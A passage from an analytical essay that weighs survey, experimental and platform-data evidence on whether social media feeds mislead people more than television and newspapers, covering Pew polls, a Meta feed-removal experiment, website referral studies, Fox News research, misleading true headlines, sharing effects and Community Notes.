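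Nothing suggests that the effect is so large, and there are other explanations for the gap. Pew Research Center found that 12% of adults under 30 were following news about the candidates very closely, compared with 46% of those 65 and over. Lee's model doesn't adjust for interest in the election, and people who pay little attention may find any news hard to judge.

### Party, and the mixture called "mainstream"

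Lee's model also leaves out party affiliation, which mattered more than any factor in the model except perhaps fatigue. Shearer and colleagues found that 61% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats had difficulty telling what was true, an odds ratio of about 2.2 (independents were counted with the party they leaned towards). The share ranged from 31% of liberal Democrats to 68% of moderate or liberal Republicans. Fatigue can't explain the party gap, since 59% of each party felt worn out.

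Leaving party out of the comparison between channels probably didn't bias it much, because Republicans and Democrats use the channels at similar rates. Television, for example, was the main source of election news for 34% of each. But an average across both parties could hide opposite differences between channels for Republicans and Democrats.

Republicans and Democrats differ far more in which outlets they use. Fox News was at least a minor source of election news for 69% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats, and conservative talk radio was for 42% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats. CNN was for 35% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats. Lee's mainstream group includes all of these, along with local newspapers and the BBC.

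Suppose that two-thirds of the mainstream group read newspapers or watch network news, and 45% of them find it hard to tell what is true. The other third follow partisan cable channels and talk radio, and 65% of them find it hard. The average for the whole group is about 52%. If 52% of social media users also find it hard, they will look no worse off than the mainstream group, even though their figure is seven points higher than that of the newspaper and network audience. Grouping the outlets this way is fair if the question is whether feeds are worse than traditional news as people actually use it, but it is little help in comparing feeds with careful reporting.

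The social media group is just as mixed. It includes both people who watch short videos from strangers on TikTok and people who read the Associated Press on Facebook. In Pew's data, 20% said social media was their most common channel, but when Pew asked people to name the source they turned to most for political news, only 2% named X and 2% named YouTube. Many of the others were presumably thinking of a news organisation or commentator whose posts they saw on social media. If so, Lee is partly comparing people who get the same reporting by different routes.

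People also leave channels that they find confusing. In Pew's December 2025 survey, two-thirds of adults said they had stopped getting news from a specific source. If 60 of every 100 people who try to follow the news on a feed find it confusing, and 30 of those go back to television, then 30 of the 70 who remain, or 43%, are confused. A survey taken then would find less confusion among the feed's users than among the people who first tried it, and television's audience would have gained 30 people who find news confusing. Lee's survey can't separate this sorting from the effect of the channel itself.

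### People who often see inaccurate news

*Many Americans say they often come across inaccurate news* (Wang and Haner, 2025) reports on a later Pew survey of 5,153 adults, conducted in August 2025. Of those who often came across news they thought was inaccurate, 59% found it difficult to determine what was true, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never did. These figures don't necessarily contradict Lee. They don't show that feeds make the truth harder to find, even if feeds have a reputation for falsehoods, because they group people by how often they came across news they thought was inaccurate, not by where they got their news.

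People who report often seeing inaccurate news are more likely to find the truth difficult to determine than people who rarely or never see it. This doesn't show that people who rely on social media have more difficulty, because both groups may include people from every channel. Suppose 1,000 people rely on a feed and 1,000 rely on television. In each channel, as among American adults generally, 420 often come across inaccurate news, 480 sometimes do, and 100 rarely or never do. Pew's results imply that about 48% of the middle group find the truth difficult to determine. The total with difficulty would then be 510 in each channel, made up of 248 people who often see inaccurate news, 231 who sometimes do, and 31 who rarely or never do.

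Wang and Haner have some evidence that people who get news on digital devices see inaccurate news more often. Among adults who do, 43% often see news they think is inaccurate, compared with 26% of those who don't use the internet or never get news that way.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that the 17-point gap is entirely due to the devices and that seeing inaccurate news makes the truth harder to determine. If using the devices moves 17 people in every 100 from seeing such news "sometimes" to seeing it "often", about two more of those 100 will find the truth hard to determine. If it moves them from "rarely or never" to "often", about five more will. Lee's interval includes a disadvantage of up to four points, so it is compatible with most of this range.

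Both assumptions are generous. People who avoid digital news altogether are a small minority and probably differ from everyone else in many ways. Digital news also includes newspapers' own websites, which Lee counts as mainstream, so the 17 points don't measure social media.

The causal assumption is doubtful because Pew asked about news that people *think* is inaccurate. Someone who already distrusts journalists will see more errors, including some that aren't there, and may also say the truth is hard to find. In the same survey, 53% of conservative Republicans said they often saw inaccurate news, compared with around four in ten in the other political groups. It is hard to know how much of that gap comes from reading different news and how much from judging the same stories differently.

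The gap between the parties in reported difficulty also shrank, from 19 points in September 2024 to 11 points in August 2025. The wording may explain part of the change, since the earlier question was about the campaign and the later one was about news in general. A Republican's election win between the two surveys may also have contributed. If answers depend on how people feel about current politics, they are only a rough guide to the quality of people's news sources.

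Both surveys are also limited by who agrees to take part. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2025) gives a response rate of 93% among the panel members Pew sampled in August 2025, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. But the cumulative rate, which also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, was 3%, as it had been in 2024. Weighting makes the panel resemble the country in age, education and party, but people who answer surveys for years may still differ from those who never reply in how confused they are by the news.

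### Feeling able and being able

Felt difficulty reflects confidence rather than ability, and using a feed might itself make people more confident.

Chung (2026), in *Confident kids, cautious elders*, asked 1,205 American adults to rate how well they understood the way algorithms select, rank and personalise content. Chung then measured what they actually knew, including how platforms filter posts and use personal data. Younger people rated their understanding significantly higher than older people did, but all age groups knew about the same amount.

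Chung attributes this overconfidence to people mistaking familiarity for understanding. Someone who opens TikTok every day finds it easy to use and concludes that they know how it works. Consistent with this, the more platforms people used daily, the more their self-ratings exceeded their knowledge, and daily platform use accounted for a meaningful share of the link between age and overconfidence. Chung notes that a single survey can't prove that heavy use causes overconfidence.

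If familiarity has the same effect on how people judge news, Lee's comparison could miss a real disadvantage among social media users. Suppose 60 of every 100 social media users and 50 of every 100 newspaper readers are bad at telling true election news from false. If 10 of those 60 social media users feel confident and answer "easy", and everyone else answers accurately, a pollster will count 50 people in each group who find it hard.

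However, Chung tested knowledge of algorithms, not of news, and confidence about one doesn't seem to come with confidence about the other. Young adults in Chung's survey were more confident than older adults, while those in Lee's analysis were more likely to say they struggled to tell what was true. Predicting what TikTok will show next is a different skill from judging whether it is true, and young people may well feel confident about the first but not the second.

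Lee raises the opposite possibility, that older adults find the news easy to judge because they are overconfident in false beliefs. Many mainstream users are older, so this would make the group look better at judging the news than it is, although the model adjusts for age, which should remove some of the distortion.

Distrust could complicate the survey answers further. In September 2024, 37% of adults had at least some trust in information from social media sites, compared with 58% for national news organisations. A person who assumes that most posts are false may tell a pollster that it is easy to decide what to believe, while disbelieving many posts that are true.

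Other research links overconfidence to both social media and traditional news. In *Truth Default or Generalized Skepticism?*, Kang, Thorson and Pak (2025) expected people who became overconfident about politics through social media to use traditional news less. Political information on Facebook was associated with overconfidence, but overconfident people used traditional media more. The researchers suggest that these people may go to traditional outlets to confirm what they think they already know. If so, many overconfident social media users also follow traditional news, and some of them will have named it as their main source.

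*Extreme liberals who rely on traditional sources* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an analysis of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, that compared people's confidence in their scientific knowledge with their quiz scores. Extreme liberals who got their science information offline, from newspapers, television, or friends and family, were the most likely of any group to overrate their knowledge, and those who got it online were the least likely. Extreme conservatives didn't show this contrast, and a pattern confined to one small political group may be a fluke. Still, it is some evidence against the assumption that people who get their information online are always the overconfident ones.

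Researchers can't reliably correct Lee's figures for overconfidence because even the direction of the correction is uncertain. They can avoid the problem by testing people on true and false claims. Garrett (2026) did this with two large panels in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* and found no significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones with the use of any of four platforms.

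## How much false or misleading material reaches people through each channel?

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to count what appeared on screen for every active adult US account on the two platforms in 2020. These counts don't depend on how confident people feel. The researchers classed a source as untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it posting falsehoods at least twice.

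Some of the table's figures come from misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu in the UTS commentary, and the rest come from AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), an Australian trade-press report on the research.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult US accounts | 231 million | 200 million |
| Share of the median user's views that came from untrustworthy sources | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Accounts that received about 80% of this material | 53 million (23%) | 22 million (11%) |
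| Share of views among the most exposed 2.5% of users | 14% or more | 10% or more |

Even a 1.1% share adds up because people see so many posts. Participants in the experiment that accompanied this count saw about 250 a day on Facebook. At 1.1%, nearly three a day would come from untrustworthy sources, or about 80 a month.

The 1.1% is also a share of everything in the feed, including holiday photos, so it isn't comparable with a newspaper's error rate. If a tenth of someone's feed is about news and politics, and all the untrustworthy posts fall in that tenth, they make up 11% of it. The real figure would be lower, because pages that spread falsehoods also post recipes and jokes. For the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, untrustworthy sources supplied at least 14% of everything they saw, but roughly 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups.

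### How concentrated is it?

The figures imply that the average Facebook user in the heavily exposed 23% saw about 13 times as much untrustworthy material as the average user outside that group. On Instagram, the ratio was about 32 to 1.

In a 2024 review of research on online misinformation, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues describe exposure to false and inflammatory content as low and concentrated among a narrow fringe who are strongly motivated to seek it out. That fits Twitter in 2016, where Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of users saw 80% of the fake news. It fits Facebook in 2020 less well, because 53 million accounts are too many to be a narrow fringe, although the top 2.5%, nearly 6 million accounts, might be one.

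There is better evidence that people see misinformation because of their own choices. AdNews reports that most of the exposure came from sources users had chosen to follow, not from recommendations or reshared posts. *What News Do People Get on Social Media* similarly found, using data donated by 472 Facebook users in the United States, that they saw misinformation more because they had chosen low-quality sources than because friends or algorithms had shown it to them. Someone who follows a page that promotes invented cures is much like someone who subscribes to a magazine that does. The feed still matters, because it makes such pages free and easy to find.

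### Taking the untrustworthy sources away

The same researchers then tested whether this material changed what people believed. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of their nearly 16,000 volunteers and left the other feeds unchanged.

Exposure in the feed fell by about 70% on both platforms. AdNews also reports average daily views of 2.6 instead of 5.6 on Facebook and 10.6 instead of 22.9 on Instagram, a drop of about 54% on each. This drop is probably smaller because people also reached posts outside the feed, for example by visiting a page directly.

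The researchers specified ten outcomes for each platform in advance, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, political polarisation and trust in the media. They detected no effect on any of these outcomes, even among people who had seen the most untrustworthy material beforehand.

The number of participants gives a rough idea of how large an effect the experiment could have missed. If half of them were on Facebook, each group there had about 4,000 people, and the 95% interval around a difference between the groups would extend about 0.04 standard deviations either way (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another). A shift of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The experiment should have detected effects much larger than that. For the most exposed tenth of participants, with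 400 in each group, the interval would extend about 0.14 either way, so the experiment could have missed a move from the 50th percentile to the 56th. Weighting the sample to resemble all users would widen both intervals somewhat.

One of Rizoiu's weaker objections in the UTS commentary is that the intervention was small, because the researchers removed only about three of a Facebook user's 250 daily posts. But those three were most of the posts from untrustworthy sources in the average user's feed, so the objection partly restates the finding that the average user saw few of them. The objection is also weaker for the heaviest users. If untrustworthy sources supply 14% of someone's 250 daily posts, that is 35 posts, and a 70% cut removes about 24 of them.

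The length of the experiment is a bigger problem. Someone who has followed a page for six years won't forget in three months what it taught them. The experiment tested the effect of removing the material, which may be much smaller than the effect of never having seen it. The University of Warsaw quotes Magdalena Wojcieszak, a co-author of the study, as saying that people who encounter such content already hold strong, well-formed views and may go looking for material that supports them. That would explain why even the heaviest users didn't change. But years of exposure could have helped form those views, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

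The participants were also volunteers. People who distrust Meta or academics may have declined to take part, and they are plausibly the most attached to conspiracy theories. This doesn't affect the exposure figures, which cover everyone.

The exposure figures depend on what the fact-checkers caught. Meta's partners published about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, and software applied such verdicts to matching posts, labelling about 180 million items over the year. The researchers counted a source as trustworthy if it had fewer than two strikes. Rizoiu points out that state-backed influence operations rotate their accounts to stay below such thresholds. If the method caught only a third of the relevant material, the median on Facebook would be 3.3% instead of 1.1%. The figure could also be higher now that Meta has ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

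Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and Meta paid some of the costs. The lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text, but they depended on Meta's systems for every measurement.

Participants could also hear the same falsehoods elsewhere. During the last weeks of the experiment, the most prominent false claim in American politics was that Joe Biden had stolen the election. Donald Trump made it repeatedly, and Fox News broadcast claims that Dominion voting machines had been rigged. Fox later paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit over those claims. Someone whose Facebook feed no longer carried the claim about the election could still get it from television, so the experiment is weak evidence that falsehoods are harmless. But a disadvantage of the feed has to be something the feed adds, and the experiment is fairly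 good evidence that these particular sources added little, over three months, to what people were already getting elsewhere.

### How people reach unreliable websites

Feeds can also lead people to false material on other sites. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, checked 7.5 million website visits by 1,151 American adults against a list of 1,796 sites known for repeatedly publishing misinformation. They estimated that 26% of Americans had visited at least one of these sites, down from 44% in a similar study of the 2016 election, even though the earlier study's list was less than a third as long.

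Moore and colleagues also looked at which sites people had visited just before they reached an untrustworthy one. They counted a site as a referrer if it was one of the last three the person had visited and the visit fell within the previous 30 seconds. Facebook was a referrer for 5.6% of visits to untrustworthy sites, down from 15.1% in 2016. That was about the same as webmail such as Gmail, at 5.7%, and slightly below Google, at 6.2%.

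The age differences among visitors are another reason to doubt that social media was the main route to untrustworthy sites. Thirty-seven percent of people aged 65 and over visited one, about twice the rate among those under 30, even though older people are much less likely to rely on social media for political news.

Counting only the last few clicks could miss much of a platform's influence, though. Suppose a man starts 100 browsing sessions on Facebook and 100 on a search engine. From Facebook, 10 sessions lead straight to an untrustworthy site and 20 to a partisan blog. From the search engine, 5 lead straight to the untrustworthy site and 10 to the blog. However he reaches the blog, he clicks through from it to the untrustworthy site half the time. Of his 30 visits to that site, 20 began on Facebook, but a count of direct referrals would attribute only 10, or 33%, to Facebook.

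If Facebook disappeared and he stayed offline instead, he would lose the 10 direct visits and the 10 that went through the blog, which is 67% of the total. If he instead spent half of those sessions on the search engine, he would make 5 new visits to the untrustworthy site, so the total would fall by 15, or 50%.

Dahlke, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Platform Referrers of Misinformation*, ran broadly similar simulations on three months of web browsing by 1,240 Americans. The simulations covered seven platforms, including Instagram, Reddit and TikTok. Counting indirect routes as well as direct referrals made the estimated effects 1.5 to more than 15 times as large.

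Those multiples apply to small numbers. snurb.info's *Pathways from Social Media to Problematic Content* (2024), notes on a conference talk about what appears to be an early version of the research, gives the percentages for two platforms. An estimated 14% of visits to misinformation sites would disappear without Facebook, compared with 9.25% when only direct visits from Facebook are counted. For Twitter, including indirect routes raised the estimate from 2% to nearly 11%. Even on the larger estimate for Facebook, 86% of visits would still happen without it.

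The simulation has to assume what people would do without a platform, because nobody observed them without one. Records of website visits also leave out false posts that people read without clicking on anything, which is how most people use TikTok and Instagram. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' data cover such posts on one of those two platforms.

*Using website referrals to identify unreliable content rabbit holes* (2025) gives only partial support for the idea that one bad link leads people through a long series of unreliable sites. Unreliable sites were better than reliable ones at keeping their visitors, but the chance of moving from one unreliable site to another was fairly low.

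### Which outlets do better on social media?

An outlet might have a small audience on the web and a large one on social media. To look for such differences among American news outlets, Yang, Yang and colleagues collected 8.4 million posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from February to July 2022, along with estimates of each outlet's web traffic (*Are partisan, unreliable, digital-born, and mass-oriented media more likely to thrive*, 2025).

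For each platform, the researchers put each outlet's engagement (likes, comments and shares) and web traffic on a standard scale, then subtracted traffic from engagement. An outlet 1.5 standard deviations above average in Facebook engagement and 1 above average in web traffic gets a Facebook score of 0.5. They then tested whether outlets with low ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade news sites from 0 to 100, had higher scores.

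Unreliable outlets had an advantage on Twitter. The coefficient was -0.80 for the full range of the ratings, so an outlet rated 45 would score 0.40 higher than an otherwise similar one rated 95. Yang and colleagues found no significant advantage for unreliable outlets on Facebook or YouTube.

The difference between the platforms wasn't statistically significant, so these results don't establish that Twitter is worse than Facebook or YouTube. The average rating was 89, so the sample contained few outlets with very low ratings, and the estimates for Facebook and YouTube may have been too imprecise to detect a moderate effect.

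Engagement also differs from exposure. Yang and colleagues cite research by Sacha Altay and colleagues on news during the pandemic, in which unreliable sources had 2.3% of web traffic but 14% of engagement on Facebook. The people who like and share a lot are a small and unusual group. If they especially favor unreliable outlets, those outlets can get a large share of the likes even though they are a small part of what most users see. Researchers who measure likes will therefore tend to find a bigger problem than those who measure views.

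The result for partisan outlets was more consistent. Outlets whose audiences leaned clearly left or right did better on all three platforms, relative to their web traffic, than outlets with politically mixed audiences. Even if a partisan outlet publishes nothing false, its readers may hear about only one party's failures. Television has the same problem, and in the United States it may be worse on television than online.

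### The same test for television and newspapers

Researchers have mostly looked for falsehoods online. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen et al., 2020) combined data on what Americans watched on television with data on what they read on computers and phones. Fake news took up 0.15% of people's total media time. News took up at most 14.2%, so fake news was roughly 1% of news by time. People spent about five times as long on television news as on online news.

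But Allen and colleagues identified fake news from lists of websites, so false claims on television could not count toward the 0.15%. Most of the evidence on untrustworthy sources has the same limitation. Traditional news looks almost free of such sources largely because nobody has assessed it in the same way.

Meta's two-strike rule would be awkward to apply to a newspaper. Suppose a good paper publishes 150 stories a day and one in a thousand contains a serious falsehood. It would get two strikes in about two weeks, while a small page that posted one lie a month would take two months. In practice, fact-checkers don't go through a newspaper story by story. A fairer rule would count false stories as a share of output. By that measure, The New York Times would pass easily, even in 2003, although its stories about Iraqi weapons did far more damage than most untrustworthy Facebook pages could.

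One-sidedness is easier to compare across channels. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise and colleagues, 2022) used large panels that tracked what Americans watched and read between 2016 and 2019. About 17% of Americans had television news diets dominated by one political side, compared with about 4% online. Television viewers were also several times more likely to keep such a diet from one month to the next. The online figure covers the web in general, and feeds might be more one-sided, as the results from Yang and colleagues suggest. Still, the television figure shows that having editors doesn't prevent people from hearing only one side.

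In February 2020, Tucker Carlson warned his Fox News viewers that the coronavirus was serious, while Sean Hannity, on the same network, played it down until the middle of March. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2020) found that Hannity's viewers changed their behaviour later than Carlson's, and that places where Hannity's programme was relatively more popular had more cases and deaths in the early weeks. Since both audiences had chosen Fox, differences between Fox viewers and everyone else can't explain the result. To account for differences between the two audiences, the researchers also used local variation in when people usually watch television, which affects which programme they see but shouldn't otherwise affect how careful they are.

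*The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (Simonov et al., 2020) relied on the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a lower number in their local cable line-up. It estimated that a 10% increase in Fox viewing reduced the share of people staying at home by 1.3 percentage points. The estimate is reliable only if cable companies didn't choose channel numbers to suit local politics.

An experiment gives firmer evidence. For *Consuming cross-cutting media causes learning and moderates attitudes* (2025), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox viewers to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week during September 2020. Afterwards, these viewers were about five percentage points more likely than other Fox viewers to believe that people suffer from long COVID, and about six points more likely to think that other countries had controlled the virus better than the United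 States. They had learned about things CNN covered heavily and Fox hardly mentioned. Most of the effects had faded two months later, after the payments stopped and the viewers had largely gone back to Fox.

Comparing this result with the Meta experiment, which began the same month and found no effect, doesn't show that television misleads people more than feeds do, because the two experiments changed very different amounts of what people saw. If each post takes five seconds to read, the three that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed each day add up to less than two minutes a week, while Broockman and Kalla changed as much as seven hours. Broockman and Kalla's experiment also changed the whole mix of stories that viewers saw, whereas the Meta experiment removed a few sources and left the rest of the feed in place. Broockman and Kalla do show that a heavily edited channel can leave its audience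 mistaken about important facts, mainly by omitting things.

### True stories that mislead

Rizoiu cites a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand of links about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook in early 2021. They estimated that misleading vaccine content fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the impact of everything fact-checkers flagged.

In experiments, the researchers first showed more than 18,000 people headlines about the vaccines and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. Headlines suggesting that the vaccines were dangerous lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated, whether the headlines were true or false. The researchers then used ratings from ordinary people and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of about 13,000 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook. Finally, they multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of times people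 had seen it.

The flagged falsehoods did the most harm per view but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, or about 8 million. Low-credibility websites as a whole received 5.1%. The most-viewed link, seen about 55 million times, was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after being vaccinated. The article was accurate, but its headline could easily lead readers to think that the vaccine had killed the doctor, which nobody had established.

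An example with invented numbers shows how the multiplication can produce such a large ratio. If flagged stories lower vaccination intentions by 1.5 points per view and get 1 million views, their total effect is 1.5 million points. If unflagged stories lower intentions by 0.3 points per view but get 230 million views, their total effect is 69 million points, which is 46 times as much. In the study, flagged content lowered intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, and unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points.

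The estimate adds up effects that people reported immediately after reading a headline, but the tenth frightening story probably has less effect than the first. It also uses people's intentions to get vaccinated, not whether they did. If these problems affect flagged and unflagged stories equally, the ratio of 46 could still be about right. But people are most likely to have seen the heavily viewed stories several times, so the ratio may be too high.

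A more basic problem is that a story can lower someone's intention to get vaccinated without misleading them. An accurate report that one vaccine causes rare blood clots would lower intentions and leave readers better informed. Allen, Watts and Rand measured the effect on a decision, and some of the 46-fold difference must come from stories that people were right to take into account. The Tribune article was more clearly misleading, because it reported a death without giving the number of vaccinated people who hadn't died.

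That article is hard to blame on one channel. The newspaper's editors failed when they wrote the headline and approved the story. Facebook then showed it to an audience many times larger than the paper's own, including people who may have seen none of the paper's other reporting on vaccines. A subscriber reading it in the Tribune might have found the context a few pages away.

Whether feeds or traditional news look worse therefore depends on how much harm a misleading item does compared with a false one. Suppose that 1,000 items from a feed include 20 that are false and 50 that are true but misleading, while 1,000 from a partisan cable channel include 2 and 150. If only false items count, the feed is ten times worse. If a misleading item does half as much harm as a false one, the channel is worse, with a total equivalent to 77 false items against the feed's 45. The two are equal when a misleading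 item does 18% as much harm as a false one.

No single value of m fits every subject. A story about one death after vaccination misleads a reader who doesn't know how many people have had the vaccine, but gives a doctor almost no new information. Fact-checkers can say whether the death occurred, but researchers need to know what readers believed before and after the story to say whether it misled them.

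## Is a claim harder to check in a feed?

In April 2018 a Texas court sentenced a man to 50 years in prison for stealing fajitas. The story is true, though it sounds like a joke. He had stolen more than a million dollars' worth over nine years through his job at a juvenile detention centre. A reader on a newspaper's site could see the masthead, the section the story was in and other stories from the same newsroom. In a feed, the reader sees only a headline, a picture and the outlet's name in small type, and the next post may be something unrelated, such as a holiday photo.

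The feed also adds information that can help people check a story. Someone who lives nearby may confirm it in the comments, another user may link to the court record, and a rival outlet's report may appear a few posts later. Some platforms attach notes or labels. These additions could make checking quicker than on a news site, if people use them and they are right.

### Noticing who published it

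Kalogeropoulos and Newman (2017), in *I Saw the News on Facebook*, tracked what British people read online and then asked them about particular stories. Of those who had gone straight to a news site, 81% could name the outlet, compared with 47% of those who came from social media and 37% from a search engine. Some of this gap reflects who was reading, since a person who types in the BBC's address already has the BBC in mind. Readers who came from search engines often couldn't name the outlet either, so the problem isn't limited to feeds.

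Agadjanian, Cruger and colleagues, in *A Platform Penalty for News?*, avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning people to groups. In May 2018 they recruited 3,008 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group saw previews of two true stories as they would look on a news site. One story, credited to The Morning Call, was about the fajita theft, and the other, credited to The Post and Courier, was about a professional wrestler's run for mayor. Another group saw the same previews as Facebook posts from the same papers. Each group had nearly 600 people, who rated how accurate, credible and trustworthy each story seemed on scales from 1 to 4.

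The wrestler story averaged 2.86 on the news site and 2.80 on Facebook, and the fajita story averaged 2.13 and 2.05. Across both stories, Facebook lowered the ratings by 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.14. The gap between the two stories was ten times as large, so people seem to have relied far more on the story itself than on where it appeared.

Because both stories were true, the lower ratings on Facebook made people's judgments slightly less accurate. But the researchers showed no false stories, and if Facebook lowers belief in those by 0.07 as well, people's ability to tell true stories from false ones stays the same. The result also helps explain surveys of trust. In 2017, 72% of Americans had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, and 37% had at least some trust in information from social media. Much of that gap probably comes from people picturing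 different material when they answer, because they believe a story from the same paper almost as much when it appears on Facebook.

The remaining participants saw a simulated Facebook feed in which another post came before each story. Some saw a post about the weather, some saw one from a reputable outlet, and others saw one from a dubious outlet. Agadjanian and colleagues expected the dubious post to make the next story less believable than the reputable one did, but they found no difference. People were somewhat less willing to read the next story or share it, and their confidence in their own ability to find the truth about politics didn't change. One dubious post is very little exposure, though, and Facebook in 2018 showed people far fewer videos from strangers than it does now.

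### Deciding whether to share

People reading a feed are also deciding what to share. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) found that Americans were far worse at separating true from false content about the pandemic when deciding what to share than when asked directly about accuracy. This difference may only mean that people share things for reasons other than truth. *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment* (Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether thinking about sharing changes what people believe.

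In one study, 3,157 American users of Twitter or Facebook saw true and false headlines about politics and Covid-19. Some rated only the headlines' accuracy, while others also said whether they would share each one. According to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*, people who answered the sharing question first were 35% worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and those who answered it after each accuracy rating were 18% worse. If people who rate only accuracy give true headlines an average of 3.0 and false ones 2.0, being 35% worse would mean a gap of 0.65 instead of 1.0.

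The researchers had thought that the sharing question might make people more careful, since people don't want to be caught sharing a hoax. They found the opposite and attributed it to distraction. Epstein argued in an interview with Husain, published in *On Social Media, Sharing Mindset Makes People Worse at Judging Accuracy*, that serious news is harder to think about when it appears among cat memes and baby photos. That may be true, but the experiment tested the effect of asking about sharing, not the effect of mixing news with other posts.

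It also doesn't compare a feed with a newspaper. News sites have share buttons too, and people presumably consider sharing only a few of the posts they see. If someone considers sharing one post in twenty, a 35% loss of discernment on that post lowers their average discernment across all twenty by less than 2%. The harm to other people could be larger, because the posts a person considers sharing may spread further than the rest.

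*Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* reports that people's sharing decisions separated true from false better when they were asked to respond to claims to the best of their knowledge than when they were asked to consider stories. The wording made no difference to accuracy ratings, so the finding weakens the 2020 comparison between sharing and accuracy more than it weakens the result from Epstein and colleagues, who compared accuracy ratings with other accuracy ratings.

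Many people also skip the most obvious check, opening the story. Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. They estimated that about three-quarters of shares came from people who hadn't clicked on the link.

### Where people go when they have doubts

The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports how people in its 2025 survey said they would check something important that they suspected was false. The most common answer, given by 38%, was a news source they trusted. Official sources and search engines were also among the most common answers, and 13% didn't know what they would do.

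Among people who would use social media or video sites to check a claim, 30% said they would look there for traditional news outlets or journalists. Subject experts, alternative outlets and online personalities were nearly as popular. Adding this 30% and the search users who would also look for traditional news sources raises the share of people relying on publishers from 38% to 43%.

People under 35 named news media and fact-checkers about as often as older people did, but were much more likely to also name user comments, social media and AI chatbots. Less educated people were much less likely to name any of the main sources, as were people who couldn't place themselves on a left-right political scale, 29% of whom didn't know what they would do. These are stated intentions, and people may overstate how often they check, but the answers suggest that having to verify claims is hardest on people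 who have the fewest sources to turn to.

Searching online to check a story can also mislead people. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge recently published news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. Among 3,006 people, those who searched were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. If 30 of every 100 people would believe a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after a search. The researchers repeated the experiment four times with consistent results.

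Searching online increased belief in false stories mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality results. When a hoax is a day old, reliable outlets may have published nothing about it, so a search for its headline can bring up mostly copies of the hoax. Aslett and colleagues found that searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, but the evidence that it did the same for true stories from mainstream outlets was inconsistent.

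A newspaper subscriber who searches for a fresh hoax will get the same poor results as a Facebook user, but the two differ in how often they have reason to search. The fajita story would probably have been easy to confirm with a search, because a real court case leaves records and several newsrooms covered it.

### Comments and Community Notes

Comments offer a way to check a claim within the feed, and reading them takes only seconds. In *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, Stoeckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of comments on 6,621 people in Britain, Italy and Germany. Each person rated the accuracy of nine posts on a scale from 1 to 4. Some posts had no comments, and others had comments calling the post false, sometimes with a link.

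In a study in Britain, a correction with many likes lowered belief in false posts by 0.13, but the same kind of comment lowered belief in true posts by 0.17. Including a link to a fact-checking site did not consistently change how well corrections of false posts worked. People apparently responded to the objection itself, with little regard to whether it was right.

Whether comments help therefore depends on which posts get them. Suppose a feed has equal numbers of true and false posts, and that a share *a* of the false ones and a share *b* of the true ones get a popular comment calling them false. On the British figures, the average gap in belief between true and false posts changes by 0.13*a* − 0.17*b*, so comments improve discernment only if *a* is at least 1.3 times *b*. Users would have to be moderately good at picking out falsehoods, and strangers will confidently call true reports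 like the fajita story fake.

Community Notes, which began on Twitter (now X), are an attempt to filter such comments. Volunteers write notes on posts, other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful, and software looks for notes that please people who usually disagree. In the basic published version, the software predicts a rating by adding four numbers:

predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + (*v* × *w*)

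Here *m* is the average rating across all notes, *g* is how generous the rater usually is, and *h* is how helpful the note is to raters of every viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *v*, by the note's slant, *w*, so it is large when the two match. The software chooses the values that best fit the ratings and shows a note if *h* reaches about 0.4.

Suppose that *m* is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Everyone on the +1 side rates a note 1 and everyone on the −1 side rates it 0. The best fit is *h* = 0 and *w* = 0.5, so the note stays hidden. It stays hidden even if 90% of the raters are on the +1 side, although its simple average would then be 0.9. A note that averages 0.95 on both sides has *h* = 0.45 and appears. (The real software also pulls every value towards zero, to avoid reading too much into a few ratings.)

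People across political lines take time to agree, and they may never agree on the most divisive claims. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that introducing the notes reduced engagement with misleading posts on Twitter, probably because most notes appeared after the posts had spread.

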